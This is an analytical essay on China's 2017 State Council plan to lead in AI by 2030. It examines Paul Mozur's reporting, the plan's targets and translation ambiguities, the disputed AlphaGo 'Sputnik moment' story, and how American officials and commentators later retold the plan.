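# Paul Mozur's reporting on China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030

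## What the State Council's 2017 plan said

Paul Mozur is a New York Times correspondent who has long covered technology and geopolitics in Asia. He was on the team that won the 2021 Pulitzer Prize for public service, according to International Policy Digest's profile *Paul Mozur*. In July 2017 he reported on a plan by the State Council, China's cabinet, to make the country the world's primary centre of innovation in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030. Researchers have since drawn on his reporting. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), for example, cites it for a remark by two professors who had advised on the plan. They called the AlphaGo program's 2016 victory at the board game Go a "Sputnik moment", meaning a rival's feat that shocks a country into a national effort.

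The document's full name is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council completed it on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. By 1 August four China specialists had translated all of it into English, and Ding recommends DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) to readers who don't know Chinese. Most of the text lists things the government wants, such as brain-inspired chips, unmanned ships, smart orchards, surgical robots, software that helps courts analyse evidence, and programming lessons in schools. The goals that made the plan famous take up about a page near the beginning.

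### Three steps to 2030

Under the plan, China's AI technology and applications were to match advanced levels worldwide by 2020. By 2025, China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory, reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications, and make AI the main force behind industrial upgrading. By 2030, its AI theory, technology and applications were all to reach world-leading levels, "making China the world's primary AI innovation center".

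Some of the plan's wording changed in English. The 2025 goal covers only "some" technologies and applications, but the headline of Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), published the day after the release, dropped that qualifier. DigiChina's use of "primary" is even less certain. The adjective in the State Council's Chinese original, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), is 主要 (*zhuyao*), which can mean "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "the" from "a". DigiChina's translators wrote "major" where the same adjective describes the world's developed countries. Caixin Global has China becoming "a major center", and the government's own English summary, the State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), has "a global innovation center", both milder ambitions than being first. The widely quoted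 sentence is therefore less definite in Chinese than in English, though the surrounding text leans towards DigiChina's reading, since the 2030 goals also include "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology" and the preamble mentions a first-mover advantage.

The 2030 goals list brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. Feldman (2017), writing for the supercomputing site TOP500, took these to mean something like human-level AI, which overstates the text. Two passages elsewhere in the plan come closer to describing human-level AI. One calls for research on systems combining people and machines whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The other, in a list of research topics, uses 通用人工智能, now the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. DigiChina's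 translators rendered it as "common AI", so an English reader would not recognize the term. Neither passage gives a date or target.

### The yuan targets

The State Council set two monetary targets for each step, one for the core AI industry (firms whose main business is AI) and one for the "related industries" that use it. The dollar figures below use the exchange rate in the government's English summary, $147.8 billion to 1 trillion yuan.

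| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | over 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) |
| 2025 | over 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | over 5 trillion yuan ($739 billion) |
| 2030 | over 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) | over 10 trillion yuan ($1.48 trillion) |

Press figures differed so much because the plan's 2030 target was about $150 billion for the core AI industry and about $1.5 trillion for related industries. Feldman led with the related industries, at $1.49 trillion. Yicai Global, in *China Issues Guidelines on Developing AI* (2017), put the 2020 core target of $22.2 billion in its headline. Both figures are faithful to the plan, though the larger is 67 times the smaller. Errors added to the confusion. Feldman's article, for example, later converts 1 trillion yuan to $150 million instead of $150 billion.

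The sums in the plan are sizes of industries, not government spending. The plan promises more public money but gives no figure, and it relies on venture capital and companies for much of the rest. The Chinese phrase for the sums literally means "industry scale", which Ding translates as gross output, meaning an industry's sales to final users plus its sales to other industries. The government's English summary supports this reading with the term "total output value". On that measure, a sensor counts once when a robot maker buys it and again in the price of the robot, so the 10 trillion yuan is not directly comparable with China's GDP.

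The plan also does not define the line between core and related industries. Ding borrowed a definition from an earlier Chinese AI plan. Under that definition, the core includes basic research such as deep learning, general-purpose software and hardware such as chips, and applied fields such as computer vision, but excludes smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots. Ding still calls the line "fuzzy", and moving a few large product categories across it could change either total substantially.

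The plan's targets required the fastest growth before 2020. The market-research firm iiMedia put China's AI industry at roughly 15 billion yuan in 2017, and Ding calculated from this that the 2020 target meant a tenfold rise in three years, which works out at 115% a year. After 2020 the core industry had to grow by about 22% a year to reach 400 billion yuan in 2025, then by 20% a year to reach 1 trillion in 2030. Over the decade, that is the "almost seven-fold increase" Caixin Global reported.

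Ding cautioned that this assumes the State Council started from a similar estimate. The plan gives no figure for 2017. If officials counted more firms and started from, say, 50 billion yuan, the required rise would be only threefold, or 44% a year. The tenfold figure is best read as a comparison between one firm's estimate and the State Council's target.

The target for related industries follows a different pattern, growing fivefold between 2020 and 2025 (38% a year) and then only doubling by 2030 (15% a year). The drafters apparently expected AI to spread fastest through the rest of the economy in the early 2020s. All six targets are suspiciously round, and the plan does not explain how they were chosen.

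### What the drafters thought China lacked

Before setting any goals, the plan assessed China's position in AI. It claimed that China led the world in speech and visual recognition and ranked second in scientific papers and patents, and it listed the country's mass of data and huge demand for applications as advantages. According to the plan, however, China still trailed the developed countries overall. It had no major original results and was well behind in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips, key equipment, materials, components and software. Its institutes and companies had not built an ecosystem with international influence, and its supply of top AI talent was "far from meeting demand".

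Much of the rest of the plan addresses this list. For talent, the drafters wanted to make AI a university discipline with its own institutes and more doctoral places, and to recruit leading scientists from abroad, partly through the existing Thousand Talents programme. For technology, they encouraged Chinese firms to buy or invest in foreign AI companies and invited foreign companies to open research centres in China. Companies, rather than ministries, were to choose the technical routes. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the analysis that the translators published alongside their translation, Kania expected the foreign acquisitions to cause friction because Washington was already debating tighter reviews of Chinese investment in technology.

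Neither the Chinese text of the plan nor the translation names the United States. The plan does describe AI as "a new focus of international competition" and says the "major developed countries" were treating it as a strategy for national strength and security. The drafters surely knew they were chasing the United States. Ding reports that some analysts saw similarities between the plan and three reports on AI from the Obama administration, and that Chinese officials used American strategy as a reference point. Still, anyone who calls the plan a declared bid to overtake America is adding a target that the text doesn't name.

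### Policing, defence and safety

Some of the plan's aims are openly about control. The plan says AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and would play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. For public security, it calls for police products that combine video analysis with biometric identification, and monitoring platforms for community management, criminal investigation and counter-terrorism. It also calls for combining AI with blockchain to build a new social credit system. The same chapter covers food safety, earthquake monitoring and care for the elderly, and presents all of these measures as better public service.

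The plan devotes a short section to defence and what it calls military-civilian integration. It calls for research institutes, universities, companies and the arms industry to set up regular channels of communication, and for technology to move in both directions between civilian and military use. The stated military uses are command and decision-making, wargaming (DigiChina's translators have "military deduction") and equipment. The government's English summary, published the same day, openly lists "military command, equipment and drills". In that analysis, Creemers warned against giving these lines too much weight, because foreign observers stressed the military while the plan had many other purposes, such as dealing with the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Kania took the military aims more seriously there, but granted that repurposing civilian breakthroughs for the armed forces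 would not be straightforward.

The passages on risk are longer than the plan's reputation would suggest. The drafters named job losses, invasions of privacy, damage to legal and social ethics (the English version has "social theories", a mistranslation) and strain on international norms. Rules were to arrive on the same timetable as the industry:

- by 2020, first ethical norms and regulations in some areas;
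- by 2025, a first set of AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI "security", a Chinese word that also means safety;
- by 2030, a more complete system of both.

The plan's fairly specific proposals include research on civil and criminal liability, a way to trace decisions and hold someone accountable, a code of conduct for people who design AI products, and supervision of both the design and use of AI systems. The plan asks regulators to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The Chinese text also provides for retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, though this comes through only faintly in the translation. Triolo and Webster, two of the translators, called this attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted", and added that the rules would reflect the Chinese government's own model of governance. That seems right, since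 a system that officials find "safe, reliable, and controllable" may be one that watches people very effectively.

### What force the plan has

The State Council is the highest administrative organ of the Chinese state, and the constitution allows it to enact regulations and issue decisions and orders, according to the Library of Congress's *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2020). The 2017 plan is not a regulation. The State Council sent it to provincial governments, ministries and other bodies under a covering notice that ends with the words "please carefully implement", in a second English version of *A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The legal database China Justice Observer lists it, as *The Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, under "Government policy". *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts,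 Cowls and colleagues, 2020) calls it China's first "national-level legislative effort" devoted to AI, but "legislative" is too strong, because the plan creates no offences and sets no penalty for an official or a company that misses a target. It does provide for annual and mid-term assessments.

The plan takes effect through the bureaucracy. Ahrens (2013), in *China's Industrial Policymaking Process*, describes the usual sequence: the centre adopts a broad and often vague policy, ministries write the lower-level policies that put it into effect, and their work is reviewed indirectly, when their heads are up for promotion. Local officials have a similar motive. MacroPolo (2018), a think tank that studied China's economy, pointed out that the State Council's endorsement gave them a new way to stand out, although the party does not publish its criteria for judging them. This is partly why some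 analysts, including Roberts and colleagues, think the plan works as a wish list for local governments and firms.

The plan puts the office in charge of implementation inside the Ministry of Science and Technology. Triolo and Webster saw that ministry, whose influence was waning, as the force behind the plan. A 2016 AI plan had divided responsibility between the ministry and three other agencies. Ding noticed that the 2017 plan leaves out those three, among them the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and took this as a sign of infighting. When the implementation office opened about four months after the plan's release, 15 agencies were involved.

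In December 2017 the industry ministry issued an action plan of its own for 2018–2020. That fits Ding's account of a turf war, but it is also what Ahrens's sequence would lead one to expect. According to the text in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the ministry meant to implement both the July plan and Made in China 2025, an older programme for upgrading manufacturing. Where the State Council had written of world-leading levels, the ministry set figures that an engineer could check by 2020:

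- face recognition that identifies people correctly more than 90% of the time in complex, moving scenes;
- speech recognition in Chinese with an average accuracy of 96%;
- translation between Chinese and English with an accuracy above 85%;
- chips for neural networks that perform 128 trillion operations a second, at more than 1 trillion per watt.

The ministry also set targets for drones, medical scans, smart televisions and factories, whose digital workshops were to cut operating costs by 20%. It pointed to existing state funds and science programmes as sources of money, and encouraged local governments to invest more of their own.

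## Mozur's 2017 reports and the "Sputnik moment"

Mozur was reporting on the plan two months before the State Council released it. On 27 May 2017, The New York Times (2017) published "Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?", which he wrote with John Markoff, a longtime Silicon Valley reporter. Mozur (2017) covered the plan itself in *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* on 20 July, the day of its release. Some later articles mixed up the two reports.

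### Money, surveillance and weapons

Slashdot's *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?* (2017) reproduces the May report's passage on funding. Mozur and Markoff wrote that China had already spent billions of dollars on research programmes and was preparing a new multibillion-dollar initiative to pay for start-ups, academic research and "moonshot" projects. Their sources for the new initiative were two professors who had consulted with the government on it. The plan gave no budget, so the professors were readers' only source for the initiative's size. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of the Chinese military's interest in AI, still called the plan "reportedly a multibillion-dollar initiative".

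Mozur and Markoff contrasted this with the budget the Trump administration had proposed that week, which would slash funding for several agencies that had traditionally paid for AI research. According to ImpactAlpha's *Will robots' first language be Chinese?*, published the week after the plan, the National Science Foundation's spending on "intelligent systems" would fall to about $175 million. The contrast fairly described what each government intended, but the new Chinese money and the American cuts were both still proposals, and Congress has the final say on the American budget.

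ImpactAlpha also quotes the May report, in which Mozur and Markoff described China's intended uses of AI as "Philip K. Dick meets George Orwell". Their list ranged from lending money and easing traffic jams to predicting crimes, tracking people through closed-circuit cameras, building self-guided missiles and censoring the internet. The 2017 plan does include policing, but it doesn't name missiles among its military uses. Because ImpactAlpha printed the list between two passages on the plan, a reader could easily have thought that the State Council had just announced all of it.

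According to the May report, Baidu, China's largest search company, had also opened a joint laboratory with the government that year, and some of the academics running it had once done research on military robots. This was probably the National Engineering Laboratory of Deep Learning Technology, which Kania dates to March 2017. Its stated subjects, including speech recognition and biometric identification, were not specifically military.

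Writers who used the July report mainly cited the professors' remark about AlphaGo, a $5 billion AI fund in the city of Tianjin, and the observation that China's focus on AI was already widely known.

### The two AlphaGo matches

Go is an ancient Chinese game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround each other's stones. It has more possible positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so no computer can examine them all. DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo to play without doing so. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) explains that the program used one kind of neural network to choose moves and another to judge positions. It learned from games played by human experts and games against itself.

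In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one, about a decade earlier than experts had expected. More than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the 19-year-old Chinese player then ranked first in the world, over three games in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Ke thought the program's play had been fairly human the year before, but that it had since become "like a god of Go".

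Chinese censors banned websites from streaming the Wuzhen match live. Axios (2017) interpreted the ban as Beijing's attempt to hide its champion's humiliation. Kania suggested another reason, that Google itself was a sensitive subject. The company had left the Chinese market in 2010 over censorship and cyberespionage, and the government still blocked it.

The mood in Wuzhen was also calmer than talk of a national shock suggests. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* quotes Jianlun Qian, who taught Go to preschoolers there. Qian had felt a crisis coming after Lee Sedol's defeat, but by the second match was "indifferent to the results" and thinking about how AI could help players.

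### Who said "Sputnik moment"?

Successive articles made stronger claims about AlphaGo's influence on China's AI policy. Just after the plan's release, Quartz reported that two unnamed professors who had advised China on AI had told the Times that the Go defeats "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. Two weeks later, The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017) said the games had "galvanized" politicians into investing. In March 2018, Axios' *Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet* (2018) said they had led China to declare a race with the United States, though the plan contains no such declaration.

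It is also unclear who chose the word "Sputnik". Ding attributes it to the professors, Axios in July 2017 credited it to the Times, and Quartz left it out. According to The Verge, the two professors helped shape the plan, which would make them better witnesses than most outside commentators. But they were only two anonymous sources, and AI researchers stood to gain if the government treated their field as urgent.

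Roberts and colleagues instead write that "two government insiders" called the match a Sputnik moment, citing page 3 of *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing who had trained as an AI researcher. In that passage, Lee makes the comparison in his own voice, recalling the view from his office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. He writes that AlphaGo's victories were a challenge and an inspiration "to people here", and he mentions no insiders. The two insiders look very much like the Times's two professors, and since Roberts and colleagues also cite Mozur, they probably credited his sources to Lee's book by mistake.

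It is unclear whether Lee got the phrase from Mozur. In the German edition, *AI-Superpowers* (2019), the sentences on the size of the Chinese audience and on the 2017 plan have numbered notes, but the Sputnik sentence has none. By 2018 the phrase had been in the American press for months, and Lee worked among the people he was describing, so he could have read it in the Times or elsewhere, or heard it from a colleague. If he took it from the Times, his book adds no independent support for what the professors said about the government.

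Lee wrote that the excitement in China "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik. Four years after the first match, Harvard's Belfer Center went further and called the defeat a jolt "as dramatic as" the satellite's launch. The phrase "Sputnik moment" was soon familiar enough to appear in the title of a scholarly essay on the politics of Chinese AI, *This is China's Sputnik moment* (Meng, 2023).

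### Tianjin's $5 billion

Roberts and colleagues and Ding both take the example of the Tianjin fund from Mozur, but draw different conclusions from it. Ding dates the announcement to a month before the plan and argues that the plan formalized an existing interest. Roberts and colleagues place it "around the same time" as the plan and treat it as a sign of how strongly central policy motivates local officials.

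Ding's date weakens the second argument, because Tianjin could not have been responding to a plan the State Council had not yet released. Tianjin's officials may have expected the plan, since Premier Li Keqiang had put AI in the government's annual work report for the first time that spring and the Times had reported the multibillion-dollar initiative in May. Even so, the fund is better evidence of local enthusiasm for AI before the plan than of obedience to it.

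The $5 billion Tianjin announced was more than twice iiMedia's estimate for China's entire AI industry in 2017. Hangzhou's later AI fund was to invest 10 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion), and a development zone in Wuhan promised 200 million yuan a year (about $30 million) to recruit talent and support innovation. But what a city announces can differ greatly from what it spends. Roberts and colleagues themselves warn that nobody effectively reviews local government spending in China, citing coastal provinces that built too many ports for prestige.

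### Did AlphaGo cause the plan?

If AlphaGo caused the plan, national AI policy should have begun, or at least changed direction, after March 2016. Most of the dates needed to check this come from Kania, Ding, Roberts and colleagues, and Triolo and Goodrich's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018).

| Date | Event | What it meant for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Robin Li's "China Brain" proposal | Called for heavy state investment in AI |
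| May 2015 | Made in China 2025 | Promoted robotics and intelligent manufacturing |
| July 2015 | Internet Plus | Encouraged new services using AI and the growth of leading AI firms |
| March 2016 | 13th Five-Year Plan | Listed AI among six critical areas for emerging industries |
| **March 2016** | **AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol** | |
| April 2016 | Robotics plan | Aimed for 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020 |
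| May 2016 | Internet Plus AI plan | Aimed for an AI market of hundreds of billions of yuan |
| By July 2016 | Approval to draft a new AI plan | Started work on what became the 2017 plan |
| August 2016 | Science and technology innovation plan | Launched 15 "megaprojects", none of them devoted to AI |
| September 2016 | First meeting of an expert committee | Began planning an AI strategy to 2030 |
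| February or May 2017 | "AI 2.0" | Became the 16th megaproject |
| **May 2017** | **AlphaGo beats Ke Jie** | |
| July 2017 | The 2017 plan | |

China had AI policies before the match. Before 2015, two state research programmes, 863 and 973, had supported some of the underlying technology. The five-year plan came out in the same month as the match, but officials must have drafted nearly all of it earlier.

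Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, was a delegate to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government. There he proposed that the state help capable companies build an open platform offering basic AI resources to others, and he welcomed military money for the project. In *China's AI Agenda Advances*, an early 2018 article in The Diplomat, Kania pointed out that the 2017 plan resembles Li's proposal and thought that the big technology companies may have advised on it. After the plan's release, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek each took charge of an "open innovation platform", which is close to what Li had asked for. Triolo and Goodrich likewise describe the government as riding a wave of private investment that was already well under way.

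Until 2016, according to Roberts and colleagues, official documents had treated AI as one technology among many that could serve other goals. In May of that year, two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, the government issued a national plan specifically for AI, and by July the central authorities had approved drafting a bigger one. The May plan grew out of Internet Plus and was probably being prepared before the match. The July approval is more likely to have been a reaction to AlphaGo, and Kania judges that the match "catalyzed in part" the decision. But that decision also built on earlier research into AI strategy led by Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

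The academy then organized the expert committee on behalf of the science ministry, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). Work on the plan may have started earlier. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020), which reports on a paper by several people who took part in the plan, dates the plan "2015–2030". If work began in 2015, AlphaGo cannot have prompted it, but the article doesn't explain the date, so this is weak evidence.

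The government's choices in August 2016 suggest that Lee Sedol's defeat five months earlier was not a shock on the scale of Sputnik. That month, the government chose 15 scientific megaprojects, which included big data and robotics but not AI. It added AI only in 2017, in February by Ding's account, though Kania dates the announcement to May. Another State Council document from 2016 listed AI sixth among 69 tasks for strategic industries, which is high but still behind internet infrastructure and better radio and television networks. China took 16 months after the match to produce a plan, whereas the United States founded its space agency within a year of Sputnik.

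American policy may have mattered too. The Obama administration published its AI reports in the second half of 2016, mostly too late to explain why Beijing started drafting but early enough to influence the text. The Ke Jie match cannot have prompted the drafting, which had been going on for at least ten months by then. Kai-Fu Lee gives the opposite impression by beginning his account with Ke's defeat and remarking that the government issued its plan less than two months later.

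The clearest official reaction to AlphaGo came from the armed forces. Lee Sedol's defeat led to high-level military seminars, according to Kania, and strategists took it as a sign that AI could one day help commanders make decisions in war. AI Futures' *Was AlphaGo Asia's "Sputnik Moment"?* used web-search data to argue that the match also explained unusually strong public interest in AI in countries with historical ties to Chinese culture. Neither reaction shows what the State Council was thinking, but both make it more plausible that senior officials were paying attention.

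The dates are consistent with AlphaGo raising the priority of AI in a government that already had AI policies and was hearing from companies that wanted more. They don't support the claim that there would have been no plan without AlphaGo. Even the first claim relies on what the two professors said, since timing alone can't separate the effect of the match from that of the lobbying and research at the time.

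Other observers had noticed China's AI policies before the plan came out. *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future* (He, 2017), a June briefing for the Wilson Center in Washington, described high-level policies, numerical targets and coordination between ministries that were already in place. Mozur knew this as well. Ding cites Mozur's July report both for the Sputnik moment and for the statement that the plan formalized a focus on AI that was "already broadly known". The Verge and Axios repeated the story about Go without mentioning that this focus was already known.

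## How the plan entered the American debate

Journalists and officials were already comparing American and Chinese AI before the State Council released its plan. The South China Morning Post's *China overtakes US in quantity of AI research*, which probably dates from autumn 2016, described the two countries as "pulling away in the research race". In October 2016 the Obama White House reported that China had replaced the United States as the world leader in journal articles on deep learning, the neural-network method behind AlphaGo.

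The Atlantic took up that finding in February 2017, in *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom*. The article opens with a large annual AI conference, historically dominated by Americans, whose organizers had picked dates that clashed with Chinese New Year. They moved the meeting by a week because it could not go ahead without its Chinese participants. Researchers based in China and the United States then had nearly equal numbers of papers accepted. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, still credited researchers in the United States with the "very clever ideas" about how to design networks.

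In May, a headline by Mozur and Markoff asked whether China was outsmarting America. In June, the Wilson Center briefing by He called China a "relative latecomer in the global AI race" and mentioned that the science minister, Wan Gang, had already promised a national AI plan. The idea of a race was therefore circulating before the plan came out, and Mozur had helped spread it. From July, people who believed in the race could also cite an official Chinese goal with dates.

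### The first retellings

The most warlike description of the plan appeared within days, in the Axios headline *China declares AI war with U.S.* Nothing in the article supports the word "war". Axios described China as catching up with the United States in research by 2020 and becoming the "premier" centre of AI innovation a decade later. That is close to the plan, although the State Council wrote of advanced levels worldwide, not American ones.

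Axios was less accurate about money. It compared "China's suggestion of multiples of U.S. spending" with the roughly $1 billion a year that Washington spent on unclassified AI research in 2015 and 2016. The plan contains no such suggestion, and its large sums are the sizes of industries. Axios may have mistaken them for budgets, or it may have been referring to the multibillion-dollar initiative that the Times had reported in May.

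On 24 July, Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, stated the professors' remark as fact in *Issue 52* of the newsletter Import AI (Clark, 2017): "AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment." He linked to the Times and to China Daily but did not mention the professors. He claimed only that AlphaGo had "helped provoke" the plan, and he contrasted Chinese ambition with repeated American cuts to science funding.

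In August, The Verge focused on the contest and quoted Anthony Mullen of the research firm Gartner, who called AI "a two-horse race between China and the US" and thought the 2030 goal very realistic. By November, writers could joke about this framing and still use it seriously. The World Economic Forum's *China or America* (2017) compared the two countries to Luke Skywalker and Darth Vader, then presented Chinese data in which the United States was the "definite champion", with 1.82 times as many AI companies as China.

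### Eric Schmidt's three dates

Eric Schmidt was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. In November 2017 he spoke at a conference on AI and security held by the Center for a New American Security (2017), a Washington think tank, which published a transcript. Paul Scharre, who ran the think tank's technology programme, asked how America compared with China in talent and innovation. Schmidt replied that China had announced its AI strategy, "and I actually read it". He did not mention Mozur or the Times.

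Schmidt called the strategy "pretty simple" and said the Chinese would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The 2020 goal is a fair paraphrase of the plan, but the other two overstate it. The State Council aimed to lead by 2025 only in "some technologies and applications", and its goals for 2030 were world-leading levels and a "primary" innovation centre, not domination. Schmidt also added the comparison with "us", though he told the audience that the Chinese government had said all this. He was probably speaking from memory, since he said the plan had come out a month earlier, when more than three months had passed, and placed the Wuzhen match in April instead of May.

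Scharre then asked what the United States should do. In reply, Schmidt reversed the Sputnik comparison from Mozur's report, in which an American company's program had shocked China. He wanted China's plan to shock America. He recalled that Sputnik had led to NASA, also cited the interstate highways that President Eisenhower built, and said, "This is that moment." (The highway programme began in 1956, a year before Sputnik, so Sputnik did not prompt it.) Schmidt wanted a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists. He said Iran produced some of the best computer scientists in the world, and he wanted them "working for Alphabet and Google".

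Schmidt's own forecast was milder than his summary of the plan, with parity coming about two years later than in the Chinese timetable as he had just described it. When an audience member asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years, he assumed that its lead would continue while China caught up very quickly. He thought the two countries would be "at the same level, possibly" by 2022, and found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.

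Before the session ended, Geoff Odlum of the State Department misquoted Schmidt's forecast, telling him "you said China will be ahead of us by 2020". Schmidt had said China would be level with the United States by then. He did not correct Odlum, but he objected to the phrase "arms race" because he thought one did not necessarily follow. He also worried about "premature regulation" and doubted that limits on exporting AI would work, because the mathematics was widely understood and AI had no equivalent of the fissile material in a nuclear weapon.

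The Defense One headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* presented Beijing's timetable as Schmidt's prediction. The article did report that he expected the American lead to last five years, but it left out his words "at the same level, possibly".

Gregory Allen, an adjunct fellow at the think tank, had helped to prepare the transcript. On 4 December, he wrote in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* that China had announced "it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025". The plan's overall goal is for 2030, five years later. Allen may have taken the date from Schmidt's speech, which he praises in the article as a wake-up call, although Caixin Global's headline had made the same mistake in July.

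The rest of Allen's argument is stronger than the date he gave. Allen reasoned that Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed them that rockets were a critical technology and that the United States was behind. AlphaGo had shown China the same about AI. Because the United States was still ahead in AI, it had received no such shock, and it might wait for one and act too late. Allen thought Chinese dominance "likely" without a massive change in American policy, and asked for a surge of funding on the scale of the space race.

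| Account | Source it gave | China's goal as retold |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, July 2017 | The Times, for the Sputnik comparison | Level with the US in research by 2020, premier centre by 2030 |
| Clark, July 2017 | Links to the Times and China Daily | A world leader by 2030 |
| The Verge, August 2017 | The Times, for the two professors | The world's leader by 2030 |
| Schmidt, November 2017 | The plan itself | Level by 2020, ahead by 2025, dominant by 2030 |
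| Allen, December 2017 | The plan and Schmidt's speech | World leader by 2025 |

The three accounts that cited the Times all kept 2030 as the date for leadership. The exaggerated 2025 goal came from Schmidt and Allen, who drew on the plan itself or on each other. Five accounts are a small sample, but they suggest that Mozur's reporting mainly contributed the AlphaGo story to the American debate, and that the inflated timetable came from elsewhere. Other writers did not use the Times. Axios' *The next big U.S.-China competition*, for instance, relied on Kania's analysis of the plan.

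### From speeches to policy

The plan soon dropped out of much of the argument. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data. He warned that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on a forthcoming academic paper, treats this as an early case of a technology company using China to resist regulation. In the passages it quotes, Zuckerberg talked about Chinese companies and their different rules but did not mention the 2017 plan.

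Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), whose 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials advised Congress and the president. Its final report came out in 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, wrote that they took seriously a Chinese ambition to overtake the United States and lead the world in AI "within a decade". The deadline roughly matches the plan's, but the letter does not name the plan, and the explicit aim of surpassing the United States is again an American addition. They asked for $40 billion for AI research and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and again cited Eisenhower's highways to justify the expense.

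The commission's assessment was more cautious than Schmidt's three dates. According to the summary of NSCAI's *Chapter 9*, the United States is still ahead on most indexes and China has "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation in the coming decade. The summary refers to "a constellation of AI plans" in China without singling out the one from 2017. It also recommends regular high-level talks with Beijing and warns that cutting research and business ties could be costly. The commissioners rejected the comparison that had started the debate, writing in NSCAI's *Final Report* that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* mentioned the 2017 plan again in its coverage of the report.

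The clearest official use of the 2030 goal came in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Exporters now needed a licence for the most powerful chips and the computers containing them, and officials would refuse most applications by default. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030". The bureau did not name the 2017 plan but almost certainly meant it.

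In the accompanying press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler described the goal as becoming "a world leader", so the department had published both readings of the plan's ambiguous sentence.

The difference seems to have mattered little, because the 2017 plan was at most supporting evidence for the controls. The 2030 goal takes up half a sentence in the rule, and the officials wrote far more about nuclear and hypersonic weapons, military decision-making and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. According to Transformer, some policymakers were also motivated by the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

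By July 2025, when the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, the idea of an AI race no longer depended on a Chinese document. In the opening, quoted by Asia Times, the administration describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and calls it "imperative" to win, as America had won the space race. Schmidt's commission had rejected the space race comparison four years earlier. The quoted lines do not name the rival, but Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, took it to be China, as most readers would.

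The policy chapters of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the document database AGORA reproduces, bring up China's fast-growing power grid, its companies' influence on facial recognition standards, and censorship in its AI models. They mention neither the 2017 plan nor its 2030 goal.

### Reasonable warnings and useful ones

A good case for the warnings can be made without the exaggerated dates. The State Council had set a goal of world leadership and openly listed military uses. Chinese AI was also improving quickly by measures that did not depend on the plan. The fullest version of this case is the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, which the political scientist Graham Allison co-wrote. It reported that Chinese start-ups had received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018 and American start-ups 40 percent. It also cited a forecast by the Allen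 Institute for Artificial Intelligence that China would lead in the most-cited 10 percent of AI papers in 2020 and the most-cited 1 percent by 2025.

The essay concedes that America led in breakthrough papers and advanced semiconductors. Some of its other evidence is weak. For example, it notes that Chinese consumers spent $50 through mobile payments for every dollar Americans did, but that gap has more to do with credit cards than with AI. The essay also oversimplifies the plan's history. Citing Kai-Fu Lee's book, it traces the targets to Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the Go defeat and omits the year of committee work behind them.

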